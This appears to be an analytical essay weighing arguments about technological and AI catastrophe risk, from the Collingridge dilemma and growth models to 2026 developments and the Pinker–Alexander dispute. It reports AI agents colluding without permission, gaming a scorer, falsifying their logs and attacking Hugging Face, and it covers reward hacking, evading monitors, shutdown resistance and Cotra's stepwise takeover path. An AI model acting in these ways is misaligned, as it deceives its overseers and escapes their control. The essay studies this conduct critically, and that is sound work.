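In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained the problem with waiting until a technology's effects are clear before regulating it. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are obvious, people have built factories, careers and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is now called the **Collingridge dilemma**.

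Leaded petrol is a good example of the later stage. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and by the time scientists had measured the harm to children's brains, car makers had designed engines around it and refineries depended on it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. But people knew more about the danger at the early stage than the dilemma suggests. Lead was a known poison, and some public health experts objected in the 1920s. Early evidence of danger may exist but be too weak to prevail against people who profit from the technology.

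The dilemma doesn't support either side. Regulators who act early may ban a future vaccine because it resembles a future weapon, but if they wait, they may be too late. Rapid change makes the dilemma worse because it leaves less time between learning what a technology does and becoming dependent on it. Collingridge himself advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse and watching for signs of a mistake, which is good advice for most technologies but doesn't help if the mistake kills everyone.

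### Does a good average rule out a rare disaster?

Pinker's graphs show what technology usually does, and Bostrom is worried about what it might do once. The urn makes it possible to work out how much comfort the graphs should give. Suppose that every major invention has the same small chance of ruining civilisation:

| Chance that each invention is ruinous | Chance of surviving 100 inventions | Chance of surviving 1,000 |
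|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

If humanity has survived 100 inventions that could have destroyed civilisation, it is very hard to believe that each carried a 5% risk of doing so. But if the risk were 0.1% per invention, humanity would survive 100 of them about nine times out of ten, so its survival is hardly any evidence against a risk that small. The chance of ruin over the next thousand inventions would still be 63%. A good record can therefore rule out a large risk per invention but not a small one that builds up. The record is even less reassuring if later inventions are more powerful than earlier ones.

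Averages can mislead even about disasters that have happened. The Chinese famine of 1959–61 killed perhaps 30 million people, more than all the famines since then combined, but a graph that began in 1962 would not show it.

The average still matters when deciding what to do, because it shows what people would lose by stopping, but it can't rule out the worst case.

### Does protection speed up as fast as danger?

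The same progress that makes new weapons also makes new vaccines. If protection keeps up, moving faster might even be safer. Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), argued that growth may raise the risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. He later worked at OpenAI and now runs an investment fund. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model under the same title. It works like this:

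1. Each level of technology carries some yearly chance of catastrophe.
2. The total risk is what all those yearly chances add up to over the whole future.
3. Faster progress means fewer years at each level, and so a smaller total.
4. If the yearly chance never falls towards zero, or falls too slowly, the total is infinite. Catastrophe is then certain sooner or later, at any speed.

In this model, a society that freezes its technology when the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1% faces that same chance every year afterwards, so a catastrophe will eventually happen.

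The danger can also fall in the model, because people give up more of their income for safety as they get richer. An extra dollar of spending matters less to them, and they have more to lose by dying. The yearly risk therefore rises while people are poor and take little care, then falls once they are rich. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that inequality rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

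The main condition is that each time people's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar of consumption must fall by more than half. If it falls by less, even the best policy can't reduce the risk fast enough, and catastrophe is certain in the end. Many economists' estimates meet this condition. Safety spending must also be effective enough that a society could reduce its risk by spending all the proceeds of new technology on safety.

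Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an illustration in which the risk starts at 0.1% a year today and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, while cutting the risk in every year by a tenth would raise it by nearly 3 points. So even in a model where faster progress improves the odds of survival, making technology safer can matter much more than making it arrive sooner.

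The model also has limits that matter for AI. It assumes that all technologies speed up together, so it doesn't support accelerating one dangerous technology ahead of the others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safety improves on a fixed timetable, however fast technology moves. Civilisation then has a chance of surviving if danger grows slowly enough, but no chance if it grows faster. This is the outcome people fear when they say that institutions can't keep up.

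The result also changes if the danger comes from *making* new things, as with Bostrom's urn, rather than from having them. Inventing the same technologies sooner needn't change the total risk, while stopping would avoid the risk from those not yet invented. A 2025 version, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that faster growth makes this kind of risk worse if trying many new things at once is more dangerous than trying them in turn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero, and may well be high, because some risky technologies already exist.

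The weakest assumption is that governments choose sensible policies. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, objected that countries, however rich, may spend money on dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. The Cold War supports the objection, since two of the most powerful countries in history built about 70,000 nuclear warheads between them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result. They also say that their model is not an argument against regulation, since growth in the model reduces risk largely by making people willing to regulate more strictly.

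Others draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same kind of model. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that if richer societies sensibly trade growth for safety, safety deserves more weight as the world gets richer.

Bostrom advises slowing down dangerous technologies relative to the ones that protect against them. The order matters even if people will eventually invent everything, because it is better to have the vaccine before the engineered virus. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that speeding up vaccines while discouraging work that makes viruses easier to engineer could reduce risk more than changing the overall speed of research. So the two sides are closer on policy than the slogans "accelerate" and "pause" suggest.

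### Is this a uniquely dangerous period?

Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which people can already destroy themselves but haven't yet learned not to. On this view, the risk is high for a few centuries at most, then becomes very low if humanity survives. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that the view is probably false, and that a popular argument for preventing catastrophe depends on it.

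Thorstad starts with a simple case in which every century has the same value and the same risk, r. The expected future is then worth (1 − r)/r centuries, which is 4 centuries if the risk is 20% per century and 999 if it is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in both cases. When the risk is higher, cutting it by a tenth removes more risk but there is less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly.

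Reducing the risk of catastrophe is worth far more if the danger will soon pass. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth as much as 160 centuries of civilisation. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries instead, the same cut is worth only about a tenth of a century. Anyone who says that preventing catastrophe is astronomically valuable therefore needs to explain why the danger will drop soon and by a very large factor.

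Thorstad doubts the usual explanations of why the risk would fall sharply. Sagan and Ord hope that people will grow wiser, but they give few details of how that would reduce the risk by so much. More unity between nations would help, but several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting everyone would multiply those governments' stake in preventing a catastrophe by at most twenty. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 per century. A misaligned AI or an engineered disease might still spread between planets.

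He thinks Aschenbrenner's 2020 model is probably the best argument that the danger is temporary, but objects that the risk in it comes from consumption, when most people who warn of the danger attribute it to technology. Safety research can also be dangerous. For example, a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. And every country would prefer others to pay for protection that benefits everyone.

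Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands his criticism. The model does address the point about consumption, because it treats technology itself as raising the risk, but it doesn't address the point about who pays, because it assumes a single planner sets policy on everyone's behalf.

Thorstad disputes the claim that preventing catastrophe matters vastly more than anything else because of the enormous future at stake. People who want to prevent a catastrophe for the sake of those now alive don't need that claim. His argument is also no reason for calm about the danger itself. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would have only about an 11% chance of lasting a thousand years.

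### Can people still correct their mistakes?

Technological progress has depended on trial and error. Boilers exploded and bridges collapsed, and engineers built better ones. This works only if people survive the mistake, notice it and can still correct it.

Bostrom illustrates the difference with two American nuclear tests. Before the Trinity test of 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere alight, but they correctly calculated that it would not. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, physicists calculated that the bomb would have the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, and certainly no more than 8 million. It had the force of 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

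Some of the world's best physicists made both calculations. The Castle Bravo mistake was terrible for the people downwind, but scientists could learn from it, whereas a mistake of that kind before Trinity would have killed everyone.

The case for calm is weakest here, because Simon's inventors, Aschenbrenner's careful rich societies and Collingridge's reversible decisions all depend on people having time to respond. But people can imagine a mistake like that for almost any experiment, so the case for concern needs a reason to think that a particular technology could cause a disaster too sudden or too complete to correct. People can usually find and fix a fault in software, as they could after Castle Bravo, but those who warn about superintelligence fear that it might stop anyone from fixing it.

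### Two kinds of optimism

In *Why I'm a proud solutionist* (2021), Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute to promote the study of progress, says that optimists can be too quick to play down technology's problems and pessimists too reluctant to believe in solutions. He distinguishes descriptive optimism, a forecast that things will go well, from prescriptive optimism, a determination to make them go well. The forecast is justified only when the evidence supports it, but the determination makes sense even when the outlook is bad.

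A person can therefore think AI very dangerous and still be an optimist in the second sense. Someone who does nothing because they are sure that everything will be fine is complacent, unless the evidence supports that confidence. In Big Think's *How innovation reshaped human life in just a few generations*, Crawford says that progress is "not inevitable" and happens through choice and effort. The falling deaths shown in the graphs are therefore the result of work that people did and may not do next time.

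His example is the chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that Britain was at grave risk of running out of food. The population was growing, farmland was limited, and the natural deposits of nitrogen used for fertiliser were running out. Crookes had figures for every major wheat-growing country, and he proposed that chemists learn to take nitrogen from the air. By 1913 Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch were doing this on an industrial scale, and fertiliser made by their method now helps to feed about half the world. The shortage never came, but Crookes was hardly an alarmist, because he had good evidence and identified a remedy that worked. From 1915 the same method also supplied Germany with nitrates for explosives in the First World War.

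## What is the strongest case for concern about AI?

People have usually managed to repair the damage their inventions did, so a good argument for fearing AI has to explain why they might fail this time. Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build theirs on two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If they do, they will destroy humanity.

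The philosophers ask how each of the two premises could be false and how likely that is. They don't claim to know that either is true.

### Four ways to survive

The first premise fails if the science proves too hard, or if humanity bans the research. The second fails if powerful AI systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity (alignment), or if people can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have a reason (oversight). Cappelen and colleagues call these four possibilities "survival stories". AI destroys humanity only if all four fail.

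The overall risk is therefore the four chances of failure multiplied together, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have already failed. Suppose someone gives every story an even chance:

1. There is a 50% chance that scientific obstacles don't stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. If they don't, there is a 50% chance that no ban stops it either. The risk so far is 25%.
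3. If AI does become that powerful, there is a 50% chance that its goals conflict with human survival, which leaves 12.5%.
4. If they conflict, there is a 50% chance that people fail to catch the problem, which leaves 6.25%.

Someone can therefore think each story as likely as not to save humanity, and still put the risk of destruction at 1 in 16. The philosophers give other examples, with very different totals:

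| Outlook | Science stalls | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Trusts mainly in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Trusts mainly in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

This method can give estimates from 0.01% to 66%, so it can't settle how large the risk is, but it does show how confident someone must be to think the risk is low. Someone who sees a 50% chance of either a scientific barrier or a lasting ban can put the total risk below 1% only if they are more than 98% sure that alignment or oversight will work if neither happens.

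The calculation also covers a few thousand years, long enough for even a tiny yearly risk to build up. So the argument gives stronger support to a claim about the distant future than to Hubinger's forecast of more than 10% within a decade. "Destruction" here includes not only extinction but also a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a world in which AI is so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices.

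### Could the science still stall?

Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI needn't be cleverer than everyone to be dangerous. Software is easy to copy, and millions of systems about as able as people might be dangerous enough if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. This is a reply to sceptics who doubt that "superintelligence" makes sense, because intelligence is a collection of different abilities and not a single quantity. It also answers others, including Marcus, who have argued that making language models bigger will never teach them to plan.

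The past year's results are strong evidence against an early stall in AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, the group reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. In November, according to *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. A gain of that size would take about four months at the earlier rate, but OpenAI had released the previous record-holder, GPT-6 Astra, only two months before.

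AI may itself be causing some of this acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, done by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR found that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the change, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. The pattern is clear only if unreleased models are included, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. A doubling of speed is also far short of runaway self-improvement. Mowshowitz thinks runaway self-improvement could be less than a year away, but he calls the estimate a naive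 extrapolation.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. It is hard to see how systems that can't reason or plan could do this.

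The most relevant result for security is from 1 December, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had strengthened the network's defences and had not planted a way in. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Until April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network. But nobody was defending the harder network during the test, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

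In all these achievements, a computer can check fairly easily whether the system has succeeded. The same is true of much software work, where agents can now rebuild complex programs that would take people weeks, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Feedback on running a country or fighting a war is much slower and less clear. There is very good evidence that AI is rapidly becoming more powerful, but the claim that it will become powerful enough to defeat humanity is still an extrapolation, and no point on Epoch's scale marks that level. People also disagree about how quickly such abilities will spread through the economy.

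### Would anyone stop?

If no scientific barrier stops AI, people could still ban it. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to a ban: people disagree about the danger, companies and governments have a lot to gain, and each developer knows that its rivals will carry on if it stops. A company that races ahead keeps most of the profit while everyone shares the risk. The philosophers think an accident is one of the likelier ways to overcome these obstacles, as the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the age of the airship. But the accident would have to be clearly caused by AI, and by a flaw that engineers couldn't fix with a small change. People also put up with many accidents, including car crashes, which kill more than a million people a year without leading to a ban on cars.

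Companies have shown some restraint. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's own safety framework. A company that cared only about winning would not have done that. But the delay was short. By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, and it announced a broad release anyway, initially limiting the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to reassure governments about safety while persuading Wall Street that their businesses were sound.

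Anthropic's record is mixed too. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who notes that the company has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risks are under control, and has said publicly that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with his own list, which included delaying the release of a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions cost Anthropic a good deal.

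On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that anyone could safely release the companies' most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. According to Daily Sabah's summary, they were worried mainly because training that rewards models for passing tests can teach them to cheat, and because models increasingly conceal their reasoning. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes one researcher as saying that if companies make models smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some employees also feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

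This is useful evidence, because these people can see models that outsiders can't. But the sources are anonymous, two dozen people are a small part of the workforce, and we don't know how Axios found them. One named critic, David Robinson, led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned because he thought the companies were not being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson is not even particularly worried about existential risk. So a person can think the companies are careless without believing that AI will kill everyone.

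### Why would a powerful AI harm people?

The second premise also needs a reason why AI would use its power against people. The usual one starts with the observation that some things are useful for almost any goal. In a review of the arguments, *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini give the example of an AI that wants only to prove theorems. It could prove more of them if it had money for computers or research assistants, and it couldn't prove any if somebody switched it off. Philosophers call this tendency for different goals to favour the same means **instrumental convergence**. An AI that followed it far enough would compete with people for resources and resist their attempts to correct it, even if it didn't hate anyone.

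Developers would try to give AI harmless goals, but training can go wrong in at least two ways. They may reward the wrong thing. One system, rewarded for earning points in a boat-racing game, learned to steer in circles collecting points and never finished the race. They may also reward the right thing in too few situations. Another system learned to collect apples and to pick up shields against monsters, then kept gathering shields where there were no monsters.

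Humanity could survive an AI that wasn't benevolent, as long as it had no interest in getting rid of people. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would be a stable solution, because if somebody built a superintelligence that flew off into space and left everyone alone, companies would then build a more useful one.

Critics have attacked several parts of this argument. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a truly intelligent system would reflect on its goals and drop the absurd ones, but plenty of intelligent people have done monstrous things without reconsidering their aims. Eric Drexler argues that engineers can build highly capable AI that has no goals of its own. Perhaps they can, but companies are now selling agents because agents pursue goals. The best objection comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that what matters is which goals real systems will have,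 not what most possible goals would lead to, and that people have a lot of influence over the goals of real systems. Bales and colleagues largely accept this, and advise readers to treat the arguments as aiming at plausibility, not proof. Evidence about how real systems behave is therefore more valuable than further thought experiments.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence so far comes from July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which tens of thousands of AI agents each had to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden code as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next, and published the results as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

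About 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to work alone, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours they had discovered how to produce the hidden code for any task without doing the task. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the code, so they began looking for ways to deceive the scorer. One agent did much of the organising and sent others hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

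In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, describes several details that surprised her. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, to help the group learn. Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts in the investigation contained at least one false entry. Until then, Cotra had known only of much simpler cheating, such as a single agent editing a test to make it pass.

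The incident matters because both safeguards in the second premise failed at once, on a small scale. Alignment failed, since nobody had asked for agents that would commit a crime to get a better mark. The barriers that separated the agents from each other and from the outside world were a form of oversight, and they failed too. The agents did all this as a means to a modest goal, passing a test, much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts.

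But the agents were not plotting against humanity. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The false entries the team found were small trials and easy to spot, and activity on the main message board fell away after many of the agents' runs ended. However, the account covers only 7 to 13 July, the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and OpenAI could redact what it considered confidential. Some of what lies outside the account is worse. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July.

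Other laboratories have had similar problems. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta reported models escaping from test environments, and the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its cyber tests, most of them by an Anthropic model.

Anthropic researchers had found, in work published in the spring, that AI systems' mistakes become less consistent as tasks get harder. They predicted that future failures would look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Kinne (2026) objects in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* that they measured consistency on tests with known answers, so the results may be a poor guide to open-ended work. The Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents pursued the same wrong goal for days, is also some evidence against the prediction, though one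 dramatic case doesn't show what most failures will look like.

### Would people catch it in time?

If companies can't be sure what goals their models have, they must be able to monitor the models and stop them. The official assessments have become less reassuring over the year. In March METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. In August Anthropic raised its own rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

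METR published its review of that report on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was still low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because training or safeguards had made them safe. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It also thought, based on unpublished examples, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

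This is reassuring about the models of mid-2026, but if they are safe mostly because they are weak, more capable models will be less safe unless alignment and monitoring also improve. More capable models may also be harder to monitor. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was better at avoiding monitoring than its predecessors, though it added that models might also be getting safer.

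Cappelen and colleagues are pessimistic about oversight in the long run, because every method depends on something that can fail, such as a tired supervisor or a faulty off switch. AI can help to monitor AI, but they expect the dangers to get ahead of the protections sometimes. They also think success would create risk, since a company with a perfectly controlled system would be tempted to build a more powerful one. These worries are reasonable over a period of centuries, but they don't show that oversight will fail in the next ten years.

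### From broken rules to the end of civilisation

Cotra thinks the distance is shorter than it looks. Compared with the cheating of six months earlier, she wrote, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects the rest to go roughly like this:

1. Agents establish a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. She thinks they will probably be capable of this within six months.
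2. They recruit newer and more capable models, and weaken the security systems that might expose them.
3. The company hands over more and more of its work, until the agents control it and the development of the next AI systems.
4. By then governments and armies may depend on those systems, and the agents can seize power by force.

The evidence for this path weakens quickly after the first step. That step has a partial precedent, because agents cooperated without permission for days, although they made little effort to hide from people. METR's account contains no precedent for the second step. Companies are handing over more research to AI, as the third step requires, but nobody has shown that agents are secretly steering it. The fourth step is entirely extrapolation. The "more than 50%" figure is an impression of how far agents have progressed along this path, and nobody knows how much further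 they would have to go.

Readers of Cotra's post raised some of the same doubts. One asked how AI would take over. Another suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete a task. A third asked why OpenAI had not run the test on computers with no connection to the internet or to one another. That precaution might well have prevented the incident, but it is less helpful as a general solution because companies can't sell much work by permanently isolated agents.

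Even a takeover would not automatically kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly treats extinction as a separate problem from catastrophe, because people live in remote places and survive terrible disasters. An AI in control might kill everyone to stop them interfering, or to take the land and energy they depend on, though no experiment has tested this. People might also lose control permanently without any rebellion by AI, and that would still be an existential catastrophe. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites work on "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose control of the economy, politics and culture as they let AI run more of each.

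### Do many doubtful steps add up to a tiny risk?

One objection to long arguments is that the conclusion can be unlikely even when each premise is likely. If an argument has six premises and each has an 80% chance of being true, the conclusion has only a 26% chance. At 50% each, it has less than a 2% chance. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's well-known argument about power-seeking AI has six premises. He first multiplied his estimates for them to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and later raised that to more than 10%.

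The arithmetic is correct, but people often put the wrong numbers into it. Each premise should have the probability it would have if all the earlier ones were true, which may be much higher than it first seems. A worldwide takeover by AI sounds absurd today, but it would sound less absurd if superintelligent machines already existed and were resisting control. If the first two premises have a 50% chance each, and each of the other four rises to 80% once the earlier ones are true, the total is about 10%, not 2%.

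Multiplication also gives the probability of only one route to disaster. Suppose there are five independent routes, including a sudden takeover, gradual disempowerment and an engineered plague, each with a 2% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 9.6%. The routes aren't actually independent, because they all require powerful AI, but that makes little difference here. If powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving, and each route then has a 4% chance, the total is still 9.2%.

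This reply can be abused too. People can invent extra routes as easily as extra premises, so a route should count only if there is some reason to think its chance is 2% and not 0.002%. Splitting an outcome into steps can also make *survival* look unlikely. Safety through alignment might require researchers to find a method, every leading company to use it, the method to work on much cleverer systems, and so on for six steps. At 80% each, alignment would have only a 26% chance of success. A small probability reached by multiplying many steps is therefore weak evidence for either side, unless someone has defended the probability of each step.

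### Near certainty or a substantial chance?

Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity's chance of survival is close to zero once somebody builds superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers grow modern AI more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system behaves well, but nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers, and the goals may differ wildly from what the training rewarded. Evolution favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, for example, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up with similarly strange goals, and they think keeping human beings healthy and free is very unlikely to be the best way to achieve them.

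Yudkowsky and Soares are equally sure that people would lose the conflict, just as someone playing chess against the best computer program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. They also think engineers would get only one attempt, because methods that work on an AI too weak to escape may fail on one strong enough to escape, and by then it would be too late to learn from the mistake.

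The last point is their best, and METR's October review gives it some support, since it found that the models' weakness was much of the reason people were safe. The Hugging Face attack likewise supports the claim that training can produce aims nobody intended. But neither comes close to showing that disaster is nearly certain. Strange goals need not be lethal, and the comparison with evolution is loose, because engineers can inspect and test what they build and change their methods, which evolution could not do. To be nearly certain of disaster, one must be nearly certain that alignment and oversight will both fail, and no experiment on existing models could justify that much confidence about machines that nobody has built.

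The moderate case needs much weaker assumptions. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of ever becoming extremely powerful, alignment would then have a 55% chance of working, and oversight would have a 55% chance of working if alignment failed. The risk would be 50% × 45% × 45%, or about 10%. Someone with these views thinks each safeguard is more likely than not to work and that humanity will very probably survive, but their estimate of the risk is close to Hinton's.

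A sceptic who gave alignment and oversight a 90% chance each of working would get 0.5% instead. The two estimates differ only because the two people place different amounts of trust in safeguards that nobody has yet tried on a superintelligence. To justify the lower figure, the sceptic needs positive evidence that the safeguards will hold, or a reason to think that AI will never put them to such a test. METR reviewed one leading company's case in detail and did not find positive evidence that the safeguards will hold.

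## What is the strongest case against the alarm?

Sceptics have offered reasons to trust the safeguards on AI, and reasons to think those safeguards will never be tested. Some of their arguments assume that AI can't do certain things, and developments over the last two years have weakened those arguments. Advances in AI don't so easily refute their arguments about how inventions come into use, who controls them and what would have to go wrong before anyone died.

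### Is intelligence a quantity of power?

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI, with money at stake. Pinker refused, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and made his case in an open letter instead. His first argument, which Alexander quotes in his reply, is that people who raise the alarm treat intelligence as "a quantity of power". He says they place animals, dull people, clever people and AI on a single scale, then extend it to a superintelligence that knows everything. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

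Alexander answers that his argument needs no theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and GPT-9 will presumably be more intelligent still. Progress will level off eventually, but he sees no good reason to think this will happen just below the human level.

He also thinks intelligence is more of a single thing than Pinker allows. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. Alexander cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, which found that one common factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. He compares Pinker's argument to a 2017 joke paper, which claimed that no machine could ever be larger than a human being because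 size isn't a single quantity. Size can be measured in different ways, since a snake is long but thin, but a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

Alexander's argument is stronger here. Uneven abilities are a reason to expect AI to be worse than people at some things for a while, but they don't show that it always will be. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that in 2022 Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to a summary of his September letter on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*.

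The rest of Pinker's argument has held up better. Alexander mentions that an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids. That kind of problem can be solved by reasoning alone, whereas predicting how a new virus will spread through a city requires facts that somebody has to collect. An AI planning a catastrophe would therefore need data, laboratories and probably a few failed attempts, all of which take time and might attract attention. These requirements would slow an AI down but wouldn't put a limit on what it could eventually do, since human scientists face them too and still built the hydrogen bomb.

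### Does being clever bring a wish to rule?

Pinker's second, older argument is that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", a line quoted in the introduction to Pinker in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He argues that despots exist because of how natural selection shaped the brains of one primate species. Intelligence is only the ability to find means to an end, and a machine that nobody bred to compete for rank has no reason to seek it. According to IT之家, he made the same complaint in September, using the paper-clip machine as his example.

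This answers the fear of a robot tyrant like the ones in films, but not the concern of people who study the problem. They worry that an AI could seek power as a means rather than for its own sake, because power helps with almost any goal, however harmless. This idea is called instrumental convergence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, were trying to pass a test, not to rule anybody.

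Selection can make AI systems docile as well as selfish. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies will select for AI systems that get results, including by selfish or deceptive means. But people turned wolves into dogs by breeding for docility. Developers likewise choose what to reward, and customers don't want an assistant that steals.

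So Pinker's argument narrows the danger without removing it. Gathering resources helps an AI only if its goal is large and open-ended and it is capable enough for the attempt to be worthwhile. An AI asked to summarise a report, for example, has little use for a power station. Most of what people now ask of AI meets neither condition, which may be part of the reason that millions of them use it every day and hardly ever catch it plotting. That experience is reassuring about ordinary use, but it is much weaker evidence about the agents that companies are now trying to sell, which work on long assignments with little supervision.

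### Would engineers be so careless?

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argues that the usual story of AI catastrophe contradicts itself twice. It assumes that people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and that a machine brilliant enough to outwit everyone would be too stupid to see that the people who asked for paper clips didn't want to be made into them.

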